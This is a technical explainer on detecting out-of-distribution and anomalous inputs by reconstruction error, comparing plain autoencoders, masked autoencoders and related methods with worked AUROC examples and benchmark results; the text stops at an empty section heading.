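# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by reconstruction error: masked autoencoders, diffusion models and their computational cost

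## How a reconstruction detector works, and why the bottleneck matters

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. Most models return an answer for any input in the right format. A classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray will also return a probability, possibly a high one, for an X-ray of a hand. An OOD detector gives every input a score, and when the score is too high, the operator can withhold the model's answer or pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term to 2017, though proposals to reject unfamiliar inputs go back at least to the 1990s.

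Reconstruction is one way to obtain such a score. It requires a second network, the reconstructor, which learns to restore familiar data from a compressed or damaged version. If the reconstructor restores a new input badly, the input is probably unfamiliar.

Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019), in *Chester*, built this check into a free web tool that estimates the probability of 14 chest diseases. Their classifier was trained on a public collection of 108,948 frontal chest X-rays. Before the classifier runs, a reconstructor trained on chest X-rays rebuilds the uploaded image, and the tool gives a diagnosis only if the rebuilt image is close enough to the original. The pixels where the two differ also show the user which parts do not look like a chest. Cohen and colleagues tested the check on X-rays of limbs, on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, and found the photographs the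 hardest to reject.

Chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou were a harder case. The detector tended to flag these too, and it was unclear whether it should. When Cohen and colleagues kept only the children's images with low reconstruction error, the classifier did better on those that remained, so the error partly predicted where the classifier would fail.

### What counts as out of distribution

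An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the detector's training data, and an OOD input comes from a different one. By that definition the children's X-rays are OOD, even if the classifier reads many of them correctly. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. *COOkeD* (2025), for instance, separates semantic shift, where new classes of object appear, from covariate shift, where known classes appear in a different lighting, style or quality. It counts only semantic shift as OOD, arguing that a good classifier should handle the rest. A reconstructor trained without labels cannot make this distinction, since anything that changes the pixels can change the error. The broad definition therefore suits reconstruction better, but a reconstruction detector may score lower on a benchmark that labels images from a different scanner as ID.

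Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs do not. For a detector trained on adult chest X-rays, a child's chest X-ray is near-OOD, a photograph of a truck is far-OOD, and the hand X-ray is somewhere between them. *COOkeD* uses "near-OOD" for datasets that differ from the training set only in their classes and "far-OOD" for datasets that also differ in appearance. Under either definition, near-OOD inputs should be harder to detect.

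OOD detection gives one decision for the whole input, whereas a radiologist or a factory inspector often wants to know where in an otherwise ordinary image something is wrong. Belli, Sogancioglu and colleagues (2018) worked on this second problem in *Context Encoding Chest X-rays*. They blanked out the central 64×64 pixels of 128×128 images from healthy X-rays and trained a network on 1.1 million such images to fill the hole. They then highlighted abnormal tissue using the pixel-by-pixel difference between the filled and true centres. A small tumour leaves most of a chest X-ray unchanged, so it may barely affect an error averaged over the whole image. Yang and colleagues place OOD detection in one framework with anomaly detection and three other related problems, and complain that researchers have developed them in isolation, with definitions that confuse readers. OOD detection and anomaly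 detection share most of their techniques, and several of the methods below come from anomaly detection, but a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in the other.

### From input to verdict

Write x for the input and R(x) for the reconstructor's version of it. The score is the reconstruction error

s(x) = d(x, R(x)),

where d is some distance between two images. The simplest choice is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. A detector then takes four steps:

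1. Before deployment, the developer trains the reconstructor on ID data alone, without labels and without examples of OOD inputs.
2. The developer runs it on a calibration set (held-out ID data) and picks a threshold from the resulting scores, for example the value that 95% of them stay below.
3. For each new input, the reconstructor produces R(x) and the detector computes s(x).
4. If s(x) exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise the input goes on to the deployed model.

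The choice of distance measure affects how well a detector works. In Chester, squared pixel error did not separate the children's chest X-rays from photographs of animals and vehicles. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, separated the two groups with the same kind of reconstructor.

A reconstruction error can be interpreted only by comparing it with the errors of known ID inputs. An error of 0.4, for example, does not mean a 40% chance that the input is abnormal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, includes a detector of exactly this form and warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

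### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives these scores to five ID and five OOD inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 |
| OOD | 0.18, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 |

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from high to low. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so it can be calculated by comparing each OOD score with each ID score. The table gives 25 such pairs. The OOD score of 0.18 is higher than two of the five ID scores, 0.35 is higher than four, and the other three are higher than all five. The OOD score is therefore higher in 21 of 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, printed as 84 in many papers.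 Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score lower than ID inputs, and swapping the two rows of the table would give 0.16.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, so a second measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection. To catch at least 95% of five OOD inputs, the detector must catch all five, which requires a threshold just below 0.18. Three of the five ID inputs score above that threshold, so the false positive rate is 60%, and the detector would raise frequent false alarms despite its respectable AUROC.

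Papers differ on which group counts as positive. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) notes that many OOD benchmarks treat ID as the positive class. The 95% then refers to ID inputs accepted, and the false positives are OOD inputs wrongly accepted. In the example, the detector would have to accept all five ID inputs, with scores up to 0.40, and would also accept two of the five OOD inputs, a false positive rate of 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels, so it is safer for comparing papers.

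### The failure of likelihood

Fitting a generative model seems a more obvious and principled method than reconstruction. The model estimates how probable each possible input is under the training distribution, and the detector rejects inputs with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and got a result they called unintuitive.

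They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like dogs, trucks and ships. They then measured the likelihood it gave to unseen CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN images, which show digits from house numbers. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so lower means more likely. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the SVHN images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so encoding an SVHN image took about 3,300 fewer bits on average. The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted, so a few odd images could not account for the difference.

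The effect ran in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. It did recur with two other types of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. For example, a model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (MNIST). For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two datasets together with the curvature of the model's density. The likelihood depended on simple statistics of the images, and the difference in their content did not prevent the error.

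Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, later reported that thresholding Glow's likelihood gave an AUROC of only 6.1 out of 100 when CIFAR-10 was ID and SVHN was OOD. On the same pair, a repaired method called Density-of-States Estimation, which flags unusual combinations of several quantities from the Glow model, reached 96.4. Likelihood models were therefore still viable, and Graham and colleagues describe generative methods as the dominant approach of the time. They argued for trying something else partly because theoretical work suggested that every repair would remain vulnerable to some kind of OOD data.

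### The bottleneck in a plain autoencoder

The classic reconstructor is an autoencoder. An encoder E turns the input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder D turns the code back into an image, so that R(x) = D(E(x)). Training reduces the average reconstruction error on ID data. Because the code is shorter than the input, the network cannot copy every pixel and has to rely on regularities in the training data. Ideally, these regularities do not help it reconstruct OOD inputs.

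*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) considers a toy case in which every training point has two equal coordinates, so all the points lie on a diagonal line. A code of one number, the position along the diagonal, is enough to reconstruct every training point perfectly. The point (3, 1) lies off the diagonal. The nearest point on the line is (2, 2), so the detector can flag (3, 1) by its squared error of 2. If the code has two numbers, however, the autoencoder can copy both coordinates. It then reconstructs (3, 1) with no error, and the detector misses it.

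Even with a bottleneck of the right width, an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs unlike its training data. If the training points all lie on the diagonal between 0 and 10, then (1000, 1000) is far from any of them, but it is reconstructed without error because it is on the same diagonal. Bouman and Heskes prove the general result for linear autoencoders, which project every input onto a flat surface through the training data. This surface extends without limit, and any point already on it is left unchanged. They also show similar behaviour in small non-linear networks. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gives an even simpler example, an all-black image, whose pixel values are all zero. An autoencoder whose layers only multiply, without adding constants, turns zeros into zeros, so it reproduces this image exactly whatever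 its training data.

With real images, the width of the code is hard to tune. If the code is too narrow, the network reconstructs even ID inputs badly, so their errors overlap with those of OOD inputs. If it is too wide, the network comes close to copying any input. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, measured this on handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders on one digit at a time, at ten code widths from 2 to 798, and treated the other nine digits as OOD. For models trained on the digit 2, the AUROC was 0.872 at width 2, peaked at 0.900 at width 4, then fell to 0.738 at width 32 and 0.696 at width 64. For the digit 0, the best width was 8, with an AUROC of 0.989. For the digit 1, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every width.

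Results at the largest widths are erratic (for the digit 0, 0.854 at width 128 and 0.954 at 256) and probably deserve little weight. An earlier layer appears to compress each image to about 98 numbers, so a code wider than that would not let more information through. The decline for the digit 2 between widths 4 and 64 is more reliable evidence.

The bottleneck width is hard to tune because the best width depends on which inputs the detector should reject. Denouden and colleagues could report the best width for each digit because they had the other nine digits to test against. Someone deploying a detector usually has no sample of the inputs it will need to reject. They also can't choose the width by how well the model reconstructs held-out ID data, since a wider bottleneck nearly always improves reconstruction.

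Graham and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder as a baseline for their own method and got puzzling results. With CIFAR-10 photographs as ID and SVHN house numbers as OOD, its AUROC was 3.2 out of 100. This means that for a random pair of one photograph and one house number, the autoencoder reconstructed the house number more accurately about 97% of the time, even though it had trained only on the photographs. When the datasets were swapped, a model trained on SVHN separated CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.4.

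These figures are close to those for likelihood (6.1 and 99.0), so plain reconstruction was no improvement on this pair. Narrowing the code did not help either, as an autoencoder with an extra layer of compression scored 2.7. Reversing the score would correct the first case but spoil the second, and the developer would have to know in advance which case applied. Graham and colleagues observe that the autoencoders do well when the ID images have simpler textures than the OOD images and badly when the reverse holds. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the same reversal in diffusion models, where low error means that an input is easy to restore, not necessarily that it is familiar.

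The plain autoencoder is still useful in some cases. In the same study, one trained on chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 96.9 against five other kinds of medical image, including hand X-rays, so it handles the example of a hand X-ray submitted to the web tool well. But its success depends on a relation between the two sources of data that nobody checks beforehand, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the conditions under which autoencoder detectors can be reliable as "insufficiently understood".

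### Two early repairs

Denouden and colleagues went after inputs like (1000, 1000), which the network rebuilds well although their codes lie far from any training code. Their remedy was to look at the code as well as the image. They encoded the training set, computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the codes, and measured how far the code z of a new input lay from the mean:

M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

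This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the numbers in the code. The final score is a weighted sum of M(z) and the reconstruction error, with each term divided by its standard deviation on held-out ID data so that neither dominates. At the bottleneck widths where reconstruction error alone worked best, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5.

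The repair works only if unfamiliar inputs receive unusual codes. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this holds generally, and conclude from their experiments that distances in the latent space do not always work in practice. *MaRS* (2026) nevertheless combines an autoencoder with a Mahalanobis score again, applying them to the features of a large pretrained network instead of to pixels.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, added a memory between the encoder and the decoder. Their memory-augmented autoencoder, MemAE, stores a fixed number of learned codes, 100 for handwritten digits and 500 for CIFAR-10. The network compares the encoder's output with every stored code, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, sets the smallest weights to zero and rescales the others. The decoder receives only the weighted average of the few codes that remain.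 Since those codes come from training on normal data, the output should look normal whatever the input was. Given a 9, an ordinary autoencoder tends to copy the strokes, but a MemAE trained on the digit 5 draws a 5 of roughly the same shape, and the difference between input and output reveals the anomaly.

Setting weights to zero matters because a blend of many stored codes could reproduce almost any input. The memory adds little computation, and the model took under 0.03 seconds per video frame with or without it. Gong and colleagues treated each of ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. With the memory, the average AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on handwritten digits and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, where it was still not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

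Neither repair touched the puzzle when Graham and colleagues tested them. The table gives AUROC out of 100, with the ID dataset named first.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 6.1 | 99.0 | 8.5 |
| Plain autoencoder | 3.2 | 99.4 | 75.0 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 4.5 | 99.3 | 94.9 |
| MemAE | 4.2 | 98.6 | 56.9 |

The Mahalanobis term helped a great deal with clothing against digits but hardly at all with CIFAR-10 photographs against SVHN house numbers. At its recommended settings, MemAE did worse than the plain autoencoder on clothing against digits. Enlarging its memory to 2,000 codes and narrowing the latent space raised its score on that pair to 91.5 and its score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 33.1, which is still below chance. The same change lowered SVHN against CIFAR-10 to 89.3, so the memory had become another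 bottleneck to tune for each pair of datasets.

### Corrupting the input

Both of the later families of reconstructor, masked autoencoders and diffusion models, put the limit somewhere else. The detector damages the input before the reconstructor receives it, and the reconstructor has to restore what is missing. If C(x) is the corrupted input, the score becomes

s(x) = d(x, R(C(x))).

The detector still compares the output with the undamaged original. A masked autoencoder receives an image with many patches hidden, and a diffusion model receives one with random noise added to every pixel. The network can be any size, because it cannot copy detail that is missing from its input. It has to supply that detail from regularities in its training data. Belli and colleagues were already doing this in 2018 with their blanked-out squares. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), a paper on industrial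 and medical anomaly detection, describes the change from reconstruction to restoration as the direct answer to networks that learn to copy. It cautions that hand-designed artificial defects may not carry over between domains, and its own method instead switches off activations inside the network at random.

Graham and colleagues were drawn to diffusion models mainly by the control they give over the bottleneck. The width of an autoencoder's code is part of the network, so changing it means training again. In a diffusion model, the operator chooses the amount of noise at test time, so a single trained model can provide a whole range of bottlenecks. The choice still involves a trade-off. With very little noise, nearly all of the image remains, and the model can return almost any input intact. Complete noise leaves nothing of the image, so the model generates a new one in the style of its training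 data, which will differ even from an ID input. Useful settings lie somewhere between, and a detector can run several on the same input and combine the errors, though each one adds computation.

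## Masked autoencoders: hiding patches and predicting them

A masked autoencoder corrupts an image by cutting it into square patches and hiding most of them at random. A transformer (a network in which the representation of each patch can draw on all the others) then predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design in 2022 to train image encoders without labels. After training, most users keep only the encoder, for its features. A reconstruction detector also needs the decoder, because it compares the predicted pixels with the real ones.

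### How the network fills in an image

Take a colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for these networks. One pass has six steps:

1. The detector cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels. This gives n = 196 patches in a 14×14 grid, each with 768 colour values.
2. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a code for its position in the grid.
3. A random mask removes a fraction α of the tokens, the mask ratio. At the usual α = 0.75, it removes 147 tokens and leaves 49.
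4. The encoder processes only the 49 visible tokens.
5. The decoder, a smaller transformer, receives the encoder's 49 outputs and a placeholder in each of the 147 empty positions. The placeholder is the same vector everywhere apart from its position code, so all information about the content of a hidden patch has to come from the visible ones.
6. The decoder outputs pixel values for every patch.

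Training adjusts both halves to reduce the error on the hidden patches alone. Georgescu (2023), in *Masked Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Images*, writes the loss as

L = (1/αn) Σ_{i∈M} ‖xᵢ − p̂ᵢ‖²,

where M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ the true pixels of patch i and p̂ᵢ the predicted ones. Since αn is the number of hidden patches, L is the average squared error per hidden patch.

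Copying a visible patch does not reduce this loss, but a network can often fill a small gap by extending the colours and edges around it, which works on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. A high mask ratio mostly prevents this. With a quarter of the patches hidden, a hidden patch away from the border has all four direct neighbours visible about 32% of the time. With three quarters hidden, this falls to 0.4%, and the network has to predict most patches from more distant parts of the image, using regularities from its training data.

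A high ratio also makes the mask more likely to cover an anomaly completely. A defect inside a single patch is completely hidden by 75% of masks, one that fills a 2×2 block of patches by about 31%, and one that fills a 3×3 block by about 7%. If part of the defect stays visible, the network may extend it into the hidden patches, and the error there will be small.

### MAEDAY: detection without normal examples

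Schwartz, Arbelle and colleagues (2022), in *MAEDAY*, built a detector from a masked autoencoder already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Earlier reconstruction methods trained a network from scratch on normal images of one product, and needed many of them. MAEDAY can run with none, a setting called zero-shot. For an image I, it works as follows:

1. Draw N = 32 random masks, each of which leaves 25% of the patches visible.
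2. Run the network once for each mask, which gives 32 restored images R₁ to R₃₂.
3. For each restored image, square the difference from I at every pixel, add the three colour channels, and smooth the resulting map with a small Gaussian filter g to suppress noise.
4. Average the 32 maps into one map E, which gives an anomaly score for each pixel.
5. Take the largest value in E as the score S of the whole image.

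In symbols, with c running over the colour channels and ∗ for smoothing,

E = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c (I_c − R_{i,c})² ∗ g, and S = max E.

The maximum suits small defects, which would hardly change an average over all 50,176 pixels, but it can raise a false alarm if the network restores a single normal detail badly.

With only one mask, a defect may lie in the visible quarter of the image. Over 32 masks, each patch is hidden 24 times on average. Repetition also helps when a hidden patch could plausibly be filled in several ways, since the network will probably produce the right one under some of the masks. Schwartz and colleagues tried between 1 and 64 masks and found that accuracy levelled off at about 32, so the detector needs 32 network evaluations per image.

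They tested it on MVTec AD, the most widely used benchmark for industrial inspection. The dataset contains photographs of ten kinds of object and five kinds of texture, with and without defects. They mainly compared it with PatchCore, which detects defects without reconstructing images. PatchCore stores features of patches from normal images and scores a new patch by how far its features are from the stored ones. The table gives the average AUROC out of 100.

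| Detector | Normal images used | Textures | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAEDAY | 0 | 88.9 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| MAEDAY, fine-tuned | 1 | 89.3 | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| PatchCore | 1 | 87.9 | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| Two PatchCore models | 1 | 87.9 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| MAEDAY and PatchCore | 1 | 95.9 | 80.1 | 85.3 |

Textures suit the method because they repeat. In a photograph of a woven surface, the visible quarter contains many samples of the pattern that belongs in each gap. A broken thread does not recur elsewhere, so the network fills its place with intact weave. But the visible parts of an object such as a metal nut may not determine what the hidden parts look like, so the network can make large errors on a nut with no defects. MAEDAY's zero-shot AUROC was 43.6 for metal nuts and 48.3 for transistors, both slightly worse than guessing, though it reached 97.1 for hazelnuts.

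Schwartz and colleagues stress that on textures, MAEDAY with no normal images beat PatchCore with one. That advantage comes from one texture, the grid, where MAEDAY scored 97.9 and PatchCore 43.4. PatchCore did better on each of the others (carpet, leather, tile and wood), averaging 99.0 against MAEDAY's 86.7. The two detectors therefore fail on different images, which is a good reason to combine them. Adding MAEDAY's scores to PatchCore's raised the overall AUROC from 81.9 to 85.3, whereas adding a second PatchCore model raised it only to 82.2. On cables, however, the combination scored 69.0, well below the 83.6 of the two PatchCore models, because MAEDAY alone was close to chance.

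When one normal image is available, MAEDAY can use it for fine-tuning. Training all the weights of a large network on one image risks overfitting, so Schwartz and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. They ran 50 training steps on random crops and rotations of the image, with new masks each time. This raised the overall AUROC from 74.5 to 76.0, compared with 75.4 when they trained all the weights. Using more than about four normal images brought little further benefit.

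The restored images tend to be blurry, and the region of high error often covers only part of the defect. MAEDAY is therefore worse at marking defective pixels than at flagging defective images. Its zero-shot pixel-level AUROC was 69.4, compared with 91.4 for PatchCore with one normal image. For tiles, MAEDAY scored 84.3 at the image level and 30.9 at the pixel level. The largest error therefore helped identify defective tiles, even though most of the defective area had lower error than the normal surface.

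Schwartz and colleagues also tested MAEDAY on objects lying on the ground, with airport runways in mind. They filmed tools and bolts on a wooden floor and on asphalt. For each surface, they labelled between 20 and 50 frames with an object and about as many without. On the floor, MAEDAY scored 95.6 and PatchCore, which had one image of the empty surface, scored 98.2. On asphalt, MAEDAY scored 85.6 and PatchCore 73.2. The sample is small, but asphalt is irregular and repetitive, so the rest of the same photograph may be a better guide than one reference image.

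Even a zero-shot detector needs some normal images in practice, since the operator still has to set the threshold on a calibration set.

### How much to hide

MAEDAY uses the 75% mask ratio from the network's original training. Georgescu varied the ratio on medical images, using a masked autoencoder trained from scratch on healthy tissue. In her detector's second stage, a classifier takes the absolute difference between the original and restored images and outputs the probability that the image is abnormal. Training uses no diseased images, so she imitates them by darkening one to ten random rectangles in restored images of healthy tissue, and trains the classifier to distinguish the altered versions from the unaltered ones.

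On slices of brain scans, where the anomalies are tumours, hiding 75% of the patches worked best and gave an AUROC of 0.899. An autoencoder of the same architecture that hid nothing reached only 0.735. This comparison measures the effect of masking most directly, since the rest of the detector stayed the same. But Georgescu also removed the autoencoder and applied the classifier to the original images, which gave 0.874. Adding the masked autoencoder therefore raised the classifier's score by 0.025, while adding the unmasked one lowered it by 0.139. On small regions of lung scans, the full method detected nodules with an AUROC of only 0.634, though this was still better than the four rival methods she tested.

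Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) arrived at a much lower masking ratio in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*. They used a public set of recordings of an industrial wood planer to detect the sound of broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards. They converted each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, an image of 400 by 80 values with time on one axis and pitch on the other. They hid patches only during training. At test time, the network received the whole spectrogram, and the score was the mean squared error over all of it. The table gives the AUROC for each setting.

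| Share hidden in training | 4×4 patches | 16×16 patches |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.821 | 0.569 |
| 30% | 0.902 | 0.636 |
| 50% | 0.842 | 0.710 |
| 75% | 0.864 | 0.710 |
| 90% | 0.842 | 0.808 |

Hiding 30% in small patches scored best, but the evidence for that exact ratio is weak. When Elrashid and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the AUROC averaged 0.864, with a standard deviation of 0.048 that exceeds the gap between 30% and 75%. They also appear to have chosen the ratio on the test recordings, since their validation set has no anomalies and so can't give an AUROC. The effect of patch size is clearer. A 16×16 patch covers 0.4 seconds and a fifth of the frequency bands, and the larger patches did worse at every ratio, by as much as 0.27. With large patches, accuracy also rose with the share hidden, from 0.569 to 0.808, so the best ratio may depend on patch size.

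A detector that uses masking only in training needs one network evaluation per input instead of 32. However, the network receives the whole anomaly as input during detection, so masking no longer protects against copying. In the acoustic study, an ordinary autoencoder trained without masks averaged 0.885 over five seeds, compared with 0.864 for the masked version. This difference is well within the variation between seeds, so masked training brought no measurable gain in detection. It did help to locate the anomalies in time. On 46 recordings in which experts had marked the abnormal seconds, the best F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.63 for the masked network and 0.55 for the ordinary one.

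The best masking ratio probably depends on the size of the anomalies, the data and whether the mask is random, so there is little reason to use 75% on a new task without testing it. Testing requires examples of anomalies, which was also the difficulty in choosing the width of an autoencoder's code. But the developer can change the masking ratio at test time without retraining the network, although it may work less well at ratios it was not trained on.

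### Which errors to count

Georgescu scores only the hidden patches. Before comparing the reconstruction with the input, she replaces the network's output for every visible patch with the original pixels, so those patches contribute no error. When she trained and scored on all patches instead, the AUROC on brain scans fell from 0.899 to 0.864.

Schwartz and colleagues count the error on all patches and report that the error on visible ones is also somewhat informative. They attribute this to the transformer mixing information between patches, which makes its output for a visible patch more accurate when the patch agrees with its surroundings. The two findings may be compatible. The zero-shot version of MAEDAY uses a network whose training loss ignored visible patches, so it never learned to copy them. In Georgescu's comparison, the network was also trained on visible patches, which rewards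 copying and probably makes the error on those patches less informative.

The detectors also differ in how they combine several masks. MAEDAY computes an error for each restored image and averages the errors. Georgescu runs four masks, averages the four restored images, and computes one difference at the end. Suppose a pixel has a true brightness of 0.5 and two masks give restored values of 0.3 and 0.7. The average of the restored values is exactly 0.5, so the second procedure finds no error, while the first gives an average squared error of 0.04. In general, for a pixel with true value x, restored values rᵢ and their average r̄,

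(1/N) Σᵢ (x − rᵢ)² = (x − r̄)² + (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)².

The last term is the variance of the restored values, so MAEDAY's score increases when different masks produce different restorations. Neither study tests whether this helps.

The measure of distance can matter more than any of these choices. Without her classifier, Georgescu scored the same restored brain scans with mean squared error, which gave an AUROC of 0.614, mean absolute error (0.834) and structural similarity (0.877). Structural similarity also worked better for the children's X-rays in Chester. Squaring gives the largest differences most of the weight, so a few healthy but badly restored pixels may dominate the score.

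### Disagreement as a signal

In *MaskAD* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues treated a region as suspicious if its reconstruction error depended strongly on the mask. They observed that a network trained on normal images restores a normal region well whether or not the mask covers it. If the mask completely covers an anomalous region, the network fills the space with something normal and the error is large, but if the region stays visible, the network copies it and the error is small.

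Hiding a patch and its neighbours raises the error in normal regions too. Lu and colleagues correct for this with a reference. They first use a pretrained network to convert the image into a 14×14 grid of feature vectors, so that they can mask and restore these vectors instead of pixels. They then build the reference, a second grid, by replacing each vector with the most similar one from a stored collection of normal vectors. Both grids go through the masked autoencoder under the same 13 masks: four hide random positions, four hide blocks, four target the positions an auxiliary model rates as most suspicious, and one hides nothing. Each position then has 13 errors from the test image and 13 from the reference.

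The distance between the two sets of errors is an optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. For single numbers with equal weights, it is found by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between paired values. In an invented example with four masks, the last two of which cover the position, the reference errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. A normal patch might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, an average gap of 0.025. A defect might give 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, an average gap of 0.3. Lu and colleagues use a smoothed version of this distance, add the ordinary average error, and weight the sum by the auxiliary model's suspicion scores.

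On MVTec AD, with one network trained on normal images of all fifteen categories, the full method reached an AUROC of 98.6. A single mask with plain reconstruction error gave 91.7, and using several masks in parallel raised this to 94.2. Adding the normal references brought it to 97.2, the suspicion scores to 98.0, and the transport cost to the full 98.6. Much of the improvement over plain masking therefore comes from components that compare the input with stored or modelled normal features, as PatchCore does. These results are far above MAEDAY's, but they are not directly comparable because MAEDAY used at most a handful of normal images.

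The best masks in this study were also small. The random masks hid 20% of positions, the blocks 15%, and the targeted masks between 1% and 8%. Lu and colleagues suggest that small masks work because the anomalies are small. A targeted mask can also cover a defect without hiding many positions, because it is not placed at random.

A detector can also compare two decoders under the same conditions. Ristea, Croitoru and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Distilled Masked Auto-Encoders are Efficient Video Anomaly Detectors*, did this for surveillance video, where the anomalies are events such as a person running or a bicycle in a pedestrian area. They first train an encoder and a decoder, called the teacher, to restore frames of normal video. Then they freeze both and train a second, shorter decoder, the student, to reproduce the teacher's output. On normal frames the two should agree closely. Nothing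 in the training makes them agree on unfamiliar content, so the gap between them is a second sign of an anomaly. For a frame x, with x̂ from the teacher and x̃ from the student, the score of each pixel is

o = 0.4 ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.3 ‖x̂ − x̃‖² + 0.3 ŷ.

The last term, ŷ, comes from a small classifier that estimates whether the frame contains an anomaly. The frame's score is the largest value of o after smoothing over space and time.

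In video from a fixed camera, most patches show an unchanging background, which a network can restore perfectly without learning anything about the people in front of it. Ristea and colleagues therefore measure how much each patch changes between consecutive frames and give patches with more motion more weight in the training loss.

On Avenue, a standard set of campus videos, a plain masked autoencoder reached an AUROC of 84.0 over all test frames. Adding motion weights raised this to 84.8, and adding the gap between teacher and student raised it to 88.5. On ShanghaiTech, a larger set, the same additions raised the AUROC from 69.7 to 71.3 and then to 76.3. The student decoder was the most effective single addition on both sets. It adds little computation because it shares the encoder and the first block of the teacher's decoder, which helps the system process more than 1,600 frames per second.

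The final scores, 91.3 and 79.1, also depend on artificial anomalies. Ristea and colleagues paste animated figures performing abnormal actions into a quarter of the training frames. The network has to restore the frame without the figure and mark where the figure was, and the classifier learns to recognise the altered frames. This discourages the network from copying anomalies into its output. However, the model no longer trains on normal data alone, and the benefit may shrink for anomalies that look nothing like the pasted figures.

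### When the network restores the anomaly too

Masking makes copying harder, but a powerful network may still predict an anomaly correctly from the patches around it. *VAN-AD* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) reports that this happens with a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet. The method takes time series from sensors, servers and other sources, and draws each window as a greyscale image with one row for each variable and one column for each moment. It then hides alternate patches in a chessboard pattern. A second pass hides the other half, so two network evaluations reconstruct the entire image.

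In Chen and colleagues' examples, the network restored normal and anomalous stretches about equally well, so both received low scores. Used without modification, the network gave AUROCs between 0.524 and 0.809 on the five datasets for which they reported separate results. Accuracy declined slightly as the number of parameters grew from 112 million to 657 million.

Their first remedy leaves the network alone and changes its output. They scale the data so that each variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training set. For each new window, they compute the variable's mean μ and standard deviation σ within that window, and replace the restored value X̂ with

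X̃ = σX̂ + μ.

In a typical normal window, μ is near 0 and σ near 1, so the output hardly changes. In a window with an unusual level or unusually large swings, the change pushes the output away from the data and creates an error. If the network had restored the window perfectly, the new mean squared error would be

σ²[(1 − σ)² + μ²].

For example, when μ = 0, this is 4 for σ = 2 and 0 for σ = 1.

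When restoration is perfect, this error depends only on the window's mean and spread. The adjustment therefore partly replaces reconstruction with a simple statistical test and shares that test's weaknesses. The formula also gives zero when σ = 0, so a sensor stuck at a constant wrong value would go undetected. On water-pump data, the adjustment lowered the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.466, but it improved results on the other four datasets, for example from 0.610 to 0.755 on spacecraft telemetry.

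The second remedy adds a penalty for observations with low probability density, which it estimates with a normalizing flow trained on the restored versions of normal data. With both remedies, the AUROC was 0.937 on the pump data and between 0.762 and 0.829 on the other four datasets. The flow without the adjustment reached 0.935 on the pump data. Likelihood provided information here that the reconstruction error lacked, although likelihood alone failed badly on photographs in the experiments with Glow.

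### From local defects to whole images

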